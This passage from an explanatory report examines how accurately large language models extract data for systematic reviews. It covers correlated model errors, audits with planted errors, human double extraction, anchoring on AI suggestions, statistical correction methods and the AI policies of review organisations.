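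*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of this method. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two 2024 models that newer ones have long replaced, extracted data from 17 publications on prostate cancer trials. They agreed on 342 of 391 entries (87%), and 94% of those were correct, compared with about 90% for either model alone. When they disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%, so disagreement was a good warning sign of an error.

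But 94% accuracy means the models agreed on about 20 wrong entries. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about four. The researchers then showed each model the other's answer for the 49 disagreements. The models then agreed on 25 of them, but about six of those answers were wrong.

Newer models can share errors too. In the knee surgery test in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, GPT-5.2 was completely wrong on 25 of 384 fields and Gemini 3 Pro on 21. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to be wrong on only one or two fields. Both were wrong on 15, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.63. On another 28 fields, both answers were only partly correct. The models may have given different wrong answers on some of the 15 fields, and the human reference data may have been mistaken on others.

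Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judge answers, the errors of models from different companies are about as correlated as those of models from the same company.

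Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14% of them. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

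Different models can make the same error because they share an assumption. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found six of 198 science questions that four models from different families all got wrong. The researchers traced four of these errors to a shared convention or assumption, such as reporting a chemical's energy per mole. Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, which offer a limited choice of wrong answers. In data extraction, several models could similarly pick the same prominent number from the wrong column.

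Models can also share errors because they receive the same faulty text. Two of the troponin papers were available only as scanned images, and text recognition corrupted the exponents, so models that read this text are likely to return the same wrong value. A second extraction method is more useful if it also reads the page differently. For the legal exam questions, the second program shared no code with the first and rebuilt each table from its ruled lines and the positions of its words.

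Agreement between models can also reveal human errors. In the troponin study, nearly all the models' answers differed from the original dataset on certain entries. Romanov and colleagues checked these entries and found a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature and magnesium values linked to the wrong measurements. They corrected the dataset before scoring the models. But agreement on a number is weak evidence that the rest of the record is right. By one of the study's counts, the models extracted the binding strengths correctly at least 99% of the time and the form of the protein only 80.7% of the time.

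### Comparison with similar papers

Another check compares a paper's extracted value with the values from similar papers. Xie, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-based Scientific Literature Analysis Using Peer Context Outlier Detection*, use a model that represents each paper as a long list of numbers, so that papers with similar content have similar lists. For each pair of similar papers, software calculates

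*D* = |*x* − *y*| / *R*,

where *x* and *y* are the two extracted values and *R* is the range of that field across the collection. If strengths in a database run from 100 to 2,000 megapascals, a value of 1,900 next to a similar paper's 450 gives a *D* of 0.76. The software adds this to a measure of how similar the papers are, and sends papers with high total scores to a person.

In a test on 168 artificial papers from six fields, the method flagged 53 papers, including all 42 with a corrupted value. In a second test, on 200 artificial computer science papers, it found 49 of the 50 corrupted ones. The paper reports this as 98% precision, but it is recall, and the paper doesn't give the number of false alarms.

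Both tests were easy. In the first, the corrupted values were three to five times outside the normal range, so a simple range check could have caught them. Neither test shows whether the method can find a plausible wrong value, which is the main reason to compare similar papers. Another weakness is that the scoring formula adds similarity and difference together, so a paper with many close neighbours can get a high score even if its value matches theirs.

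This check can't distinguish a correct but surprising result from an extraction error. The researchers acknowledge that it can't yet do so when similar papers report different values because they used different methods. It also can't find a mistake that the model repeats in every similar paper.

### A model reviewing a finished table

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could find mistakes in a finished table when given the sources, and it did very badly. In the test, run in autumn 2024, the researchers added errors to a table covering ten documents, mostly about health and planning policy, and told the model to compare the entries carefully with the PDFs.

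By the researchers' count, the automatic check found 2 of 39 errors. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and all seven wrong policy objectives, and it missed the swapped rows and columns. It also accepted three of four sentences that the researchers had inserted at random, giving page numbers for two of them.

Yet the same model had gotten the publication year right for all ten documents when it extracted the data itself. It could read the dates but didn't reliably compare them with the table. Having a model extract each value again without seeing the existing entry, and then having software compare the two, may work better. This would still miss errors that both extractions share.

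The closest tests of 2026 models plant errors in scientific papers instead of extraction tables. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, added 357 errors to 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. A panel of models judged whether each review had found them. These are some of the results for astrophysics:

| Reviewer | Numerical errors found | Citation errors found | All errors found |
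|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 13.3% | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 55.8% | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 80.0% | 22.2% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 79.1% | 20.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt and tools | 91.1% | 26.7% | 61.0% |
| Skepthical, the researchers' own system | 80.0% | 46.7% | 70.6% |

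The model and the instructions both made a large difference. Opus 4.7 also found more numerical errors when it could write and run code to check the arithmetic, but the margins of error are wide because there were only 15 papers. Most reviewers had a false-positive rate below 10% on papers without planted errors.

The citation errors are the most relevant to data extraction because they misstate what another paper says. A reviewer usually has to compare a statement with a second document to catch one, just as it would check an extracted table against its sources. Skepthical, the only system that always had to retrieve the cited papers, found 46.7% of these errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such lead on the machine learning papers, possibly because the models could already recall more of that literature without retrieving it.

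A more specific request can help weaker models too. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models found 12.1% of planted errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when asked to verify the manuscript. With the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any of the reversed trends, which resemble swapped treatment groups in an extraction table.

Having a model review its own work also carries a risk. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues in which language models favoured their own output.

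Song tested whether a different model makes a better reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Opus, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. The second reviewer's skill may matter as much as its independence.

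## Human checking and statistical correction

Software misses many errors. People can check every entry before anyone uses the data, or check a random sample and use the results to correct the final estimate.

### Three ways to add a second reader

In independent double extraction, two people extract the same data without seeing each other's entries, then compare them and settle the differences. Cochrane requires this for outcome data, according to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, while reviews with less time may have one person extract and another verify. A model can produce entries for a person to verify or act as the second extractor in double extraction.

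| Arrangement | What the second reader sees | Errors likely to survive | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people extract independently | Only the paper | Mistakes both people make | Two extractions, plus settling differences |
| A person verifies a model's entries | The paper and the model's entries | Plausible wrong entries and omissions | One check |
| A person and a model extract independently | Only the paper | Mistakes the person and the model share | One extraction, plus settling differences |

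Suppose a person and a model would each get 100 of 1,000 entries wrong. If a person checks the model's entries and catches 70% of the errors, 30 remain. If the person and the model instead extract the data separately and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only about 10 entries, but someone has to settle about 180 disagreements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 37 entries, which could be worse than checking. The better choice depends on how many errors checkers notice and how many mistakes people and models share, and researchers have measured neither well.

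The model also has to be accurate enough to make the comparison worthwhile. In the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit got about a quarter of the review-specific variables wrong, so it would have produced many false alarms as a second extractor.

### A trial of double extraction

Double extraction by people is the usual standard, but it leaves many errors. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized crossover trial with 100 participants at a university and a hospital that teach evidence-based medicine. Each participant extracted data from ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments, in random order. The participants then cross-checked the results.

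| Share of trials with errors | Drug trials | Trials of other treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Before cross-checking | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| After cross-checking | 44.9% | 39.5% |

Cross-checking removed about a third of the errors by this measure. The rates are high partly because they are per trial, and a trial presumably counted as wrong if any of its numbers was wrong. If each trial had 12 numbers and errors were independent, an error rate of 8% per number would mean that 63% of trials had at least one error. The task was also difficult because participants extracted only yes-or-no data on harms, which papers often report poorly.

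Even so, cross-checking should have removed more errors if the participants' mistakes were unrelated. Two people who each get 60% of trials wrong would then both make errors in 36% of them. Those errors would often be in different numbers, so comparing the two extractions would expose them. Yet about 40% of the trials still had errors after cross-checking. The participants may often have made the same mistake, or resolved a disagreement by choosing the wrong number.

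Tang and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider triple extraction. A third person would probably catch more slips, but three people can misread an unclear paper or definition in the same way. Clearer outcome definitions might help more, since unclear definitions were common among the problem cases Xu and colleagues found in reviews of harms.

### Anchoring on a suggested answer

A person who verifies a model's entries sees the model's answer before forming their own. This can lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. For example, a verifier may look for reasons to accept the model's entry of "12 weeks" when someone who hadn't seen it would have chosen the results at 6 weeks.

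*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this in a preregistered experiment with 350 online workers and 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 themes. One group worked without help. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

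| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that most people also chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the people's labels | 47% | 79% (text suggestions) |

The suggestions didn't save time, although the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They did about as well as the others on basic comprehension questions, so they hadn't stopped reading.

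The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude. Without them, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motivation for vaccination decisions, with 4 excerpts under the majority labels. With text suggestions, the count rose to 19 and the theme tied for second place.

GPT-4's F1 score rose because people's labels moved closer to its own, which were the same in both comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B gained just as much, rising from 44% to 79%, when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A team that builds its reference data by approving a model's output will therefore overestimate that model's accuracy.

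Some of the suggestions may have been better than the labels people chose alone. The themes were subjective, and people without suggestions often disagreed, so the experiment is clearer evidence that suggestions influence people than that they make the labels worse. Experts might resist suggestions more than online workers do, and a patient count leaves less room for interpretation than a theme. But choosing between two outcomes or two groups of patients can also require judgement. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing alternatives or the model's confidence might weaken the effect. A simpler safeguard is to hide the model's entry until the checker has recorded an answer, at least for the most important numbers.

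### Why checkers miss omissions

A person can verify a filled cell by going to the page the model cited and comparing the number with its label. A blank cell has no cited page, so the person has to search the whole paper, including its tables and supplements, to confirm that the information isn't there. If the model has left out an entire treatment group, the table may not contain a blank cell to prompt that search.

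Suppose a model fills 850 of 1,000 cells. 50 of the filled cells are wrong, and 60 of the 150 blanks are omissions, where the model missed a value it should have extracted. A checker who reads only the cited passages and catches 80% of the wrong entries leaves 10 wrong entries and all 60 omissions. Omissions then make up 86% of the 70 remaining errors. The checker may never notice the omissions, because nearly every filled cell is now correct.

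Independent extraction catches omissions better than verification does, because a value that one reader misses shows up as a disagreement if the other finds it. This works even if the second reader is a model with mediocre accuracy, as long as the model finds some of the values that the person missed. When only verification is practical, the checker can list the treatment groups, outcomes and time points in the paper before opening the model's table. Comparing the list with the table reveals missing rows, and searching the paper for each blank outcome field can find many of the other omissions.

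### Auditing a random sample

A large database may contain too many entries to check individually. An audit of a random sample can then put a limit on the error rate. If a share *e* of the entries is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen entries are all correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate *e* at which an audit of *n* randomly chosen entries would have a 5% chance of finding no errors. For small error rates, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If an audit of 300 entries finds no errors, the bound is about 1%. If the true error rate were above 1%, an audit of that size would find at least one error more than 95% of the time.

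| Randomly chosen entries, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |

One error among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. These errors still count after the auditor corrects them, because the rest of the database still contains similar ones. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 80%, finding no errors in 300 entries gives a bound of 1.25%.

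An audit that finds no errors can still have missed serious ones if they are rare overall but concentrated in a few fields. For example, a database of 10,000 entries might include 500 outcome numbers, 20 of which have serious errors. A simple random sample of 300 entries would include only about 15 outcome numbers and would have about a 55% chance of containing no serious errors. A stratified sample draws separately from each group of entries. If the auditor draws 150 outcome numbers and 150 other entries, the chance of missing all the serious errors falls well below 1%.

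The auditor then has to weight the results, because outcome numbers make up half of the sample but only 5% of the database. If 4% of the sampled outcome numbers are wrong and all the other sampled values are right, the estimated overall error rate is 0.05 × 4%, or 0.2%. For a meta-analysis, the 4% error rate among outcome numbers matters more. Other useful groups to sample separately are blank cells, values read from figures, scanned papers and trials with many treatment groups.

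Clustering also weakens an audit, because 25 entries from one paper provide less information than 25 entries from different papers. If the sample has *m* entries from each paper, and errors in the same paper have a correlation of *r*, the effective sample size is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.2, 300 entries from 12 papers are equivalent to about 52 independent entries, so an audit that finds no errors gives an upper bound on the error rate of nearly 6% instead of 1%. Checking one or two fields from each of many papers gives a tighter bound, but opening more papers takes longer.

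Some errors necessarily lead to others. In the protocol for testing Claude Sonnet 4.6, 26 of the 70 fields depend on other fields. For example, a model that picks the wrong primary outcome will also get that outcome's timing and result wrong. The researchers plan to count only the first of these linked mistakes. This avoids exaggerating the number of separate errors, but the table still contains several wrong entries.

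### Subtracting the model's error

Finding the error rate doesn't fix the final result. In a large dataset, researchers can also estimate how far the model's labels push the result in one direction, then subtract that amount. Prediction-powered inference does this with a random subset that people label by hand. For an average, the corrected estimate is

(average model label in all *N* items) − (average of model label minus hand label in the *n* checked items).

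Suppose a model labels 40% of 50,000 speeches as negative. Researchers choose 500 speeches at random and label them by hand, without seeing the model's answers. The model labels 205 of these as negative, and the researchers label 170 as negative. The model's count is 35 too high, which is 7% of the sample, so the corrected share for all the speeches is 40 − 7 = 33%.

The uncertainty comes mostly from the hand-labelled sample. Its standard error is approximately

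√(*V*₁/*N* + *V*₂/*n*),

where *V*₁ is the variance of the model's labels and *V*₂ is the variance of the differences between model and hand labels. If the 35 extra labels come from 50 false positives and 15 misses, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points.

| Method | Estimated share | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 40% | ±0.4 points |
| 500 hand labels only | 34% | ±4.2 points |
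| Model labels with correction | 33% | ±3.1 points |

The model's labels alone give a precise but wrong estimate. With the correction, they reduce the margin of error as much as about 380 more hand labels would. The benefit depends on how closely the model's labels track the hand labels. If the model's errors vary a lot, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the hand labels alone, so some versions of the method give a poor model's labels less weight.

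Researchers comparing groups need to correct each group's estimate separately. In the earlier example of two parties' speeches, differential error made true rates of 40% and 30% look like 40% and 43%. With 250 hand-labelled speeches from each party, the correction would on average restore the 10-point gap, with a margin of error of about 7 points. With 50 from each, the margin would be about 16 points, and the researchers would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time.

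This helps explain why corrections in *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reduced false differences but made analyses miss more real ones. Baumann and colleagues also found that analyses using only 100 human labels produced false differences about 10% of the time, much less often than analyses that mixed human and model labels without correction.

### Design-based supervised learning

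Researchers often want to use labels in a regression, and they may have good reasons to hand-label some texts more often than others. Design-based supervised learning, one of the methods that Baumann and colleagues tested, allows for both. It gives each hand-labelled text a corrected label,

model label + (hand label − model label) / *π*,

where *π* is the probability that the researchers would choose that text for hand labelling. Every other text keeps its model label. The researchers then put all these labels into the regression. The method can also use the hand labels to train a statistical model that improves the predictions before this correction.

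In the example where people checked 500 of 50,000 speeches, *π* is 0.01. If the model labels a speech 1 (negative) and a person labels it 0, the corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.01, or −99. The correction is this large because it also accounts for similar errors in the speeches that nobody checked, so −99 isn't meaningful as a label for one speech. The average of all 50,000 corrected labels is again 33%.

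If researchers think the model struggles with long speeches, they can randomly choose 5% of those and 0.5% of the short ones to check. Each error they find then has a weight of 20 in a long speech and 200 in a short one. The method is called "design-based" because it relies on these known selection probabilities, so it works even if the model is inaccurate.

### When the correction fails

Both methods assume that the researchers chose the checked items at random with known probabilities, and that every item had some chance of selection. They also assume that the same model and prompt labelled the whole dataset, and that the hand labels are correct.

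If the checked sample isn't random, the measured error may not apply to the rest of the data. Suppose half the speeches are short, and the model overstates the share of negative speeches by 2 percentage points among short speeches and 12 among long ones. If the model's overall estimate is 40%, a researcher who checks only short speeches will subtract 2 points instead of 7 and report 38% instead of 33%. Checking only the items on which two models disagree causes a similar problem, because it misses items that both models got wrong in the same way.

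An audit from another project can't replace checking a new sample. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Pangakis and Wolken, 2025) found that the quality of GPT-4's labels varied significantly between tasks, even within the same dataset. Researchers also shouldn't choose the prompt using the same sample they use to measure accuracy.

Errors in the hand labels pass straight into the corrected estimate. If people overlook enough negative speeches to lower their own estimate by 5 points, the correction lowers the final estimate by the same 5 points. Hansen points out that averaging labellers' answers cancels their errors only if there are many labellers and the errors are evenly spread around zero. If everyone follows the same faulty rule, the average is wrong too.

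Anchoring can make the correction fail without any visible sign. Suppose the people in the 500-speech example see the model's labels first and accept 80% of its mistakes. The measured overcount falls from 7 percentage points to 1.4, so the corrected estimate becomes 38.6% instead of 33%. The small correction also makes the model look accurate. Hiding the labels may not be enough, because hired labellers can consult a model themselves. Hansen cites a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46% of online workers used language models for their tasks.

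These corrections apply to averages and regressions, and they don't identify which unchecked entries are wrong. That is acceptable for 50,000 speeches, but a single wrong standard error can make a meta-analysis of five trials give the wrong answer. Checking one trial at random gives little information about the other four, so researchers doing a small meta-analysis need to check every number that enters the calculation.

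### What review organisations require

Four organisations that publish systematic reviews have a joint policy on AI. They are Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (an Australian health research organisation) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Their policy, *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's methods or integrity. Authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the model's mistakes.

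Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, which includes extracting numbers from a study. They don't generally have to declare help with spelling or grammar. Flemyng and colleagues expect authors to plan the use of AI in the review's protocol and to report:

- the tool's name, version and date of use, and the tasks it performed
- evidence that the tool works well enough for this review, including the effect of its errors
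- the steps they took to verify its output
- its limitations, and any financial or other interest they have in it

Where practical, authors should also publish their prompts, the model's outputs, the data and the code.

The policy builds on RAISE, a set of guidance papers on responsible AI use in research reviews. In June 2026, Cochrane's head of editorial policy explained how to apply it in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026). The recommendation for every tool based on a language model is to "proceed with mitigations", meaning authors must verify the tool's output or test it within their own review. Reasons to reject a tool include a lack of published tests in a relevant setting and evidence that comes only from its developer.

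Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, distinguish verification, which checks whether particular outputs are correct, from validation, which tests whether the tool performs well enough for the review. They list data extraction among the tasks that require validation. A team that corrects a model's table but never measures how often the model was wrong may therefore not meet this requirement, although Flemyng's explanation seems to allow either verification or validation.

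The policy also requires human oversight, but a person doesn't necessarily have to read every entry. According to Flemyng, authors meet this requirement if they take responsibility, justify the tool and report its use properly. The organisations don't set a minimum number of entries to check or a minimum accuracy.

For CESAR, Cochrane's comparison of AI tools, Flemyng gives slightly different limits from those in Gartlehner's presentation. The minimum recall is 92% instead of 90%, and the upper end of its confidence interval must reach 97% instead of 98%. A tool also fails if the upper end of the confidence interval for its rate of major errors is above 2%. Even with no major errors, a tool would need at least 150 checked entries to meet this limit.

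That limit may contain a mistake. Flemyng explains that a tool should fail if even its most optimistic estimate misses the target. For an error rate, that estimate would be the lower end of the interval. A 2% limit is demanding under either reading, since neither process in the 2025 trial of AI-assisted extraction had a rate of major errors that low.

In September 2026, Cochrane reported that its methods groups were helping to revise several standards for conducting and reporting reviews. One of them, the widely used PRISMA 2020 reporting checklist, will gain guidance on AI tools.
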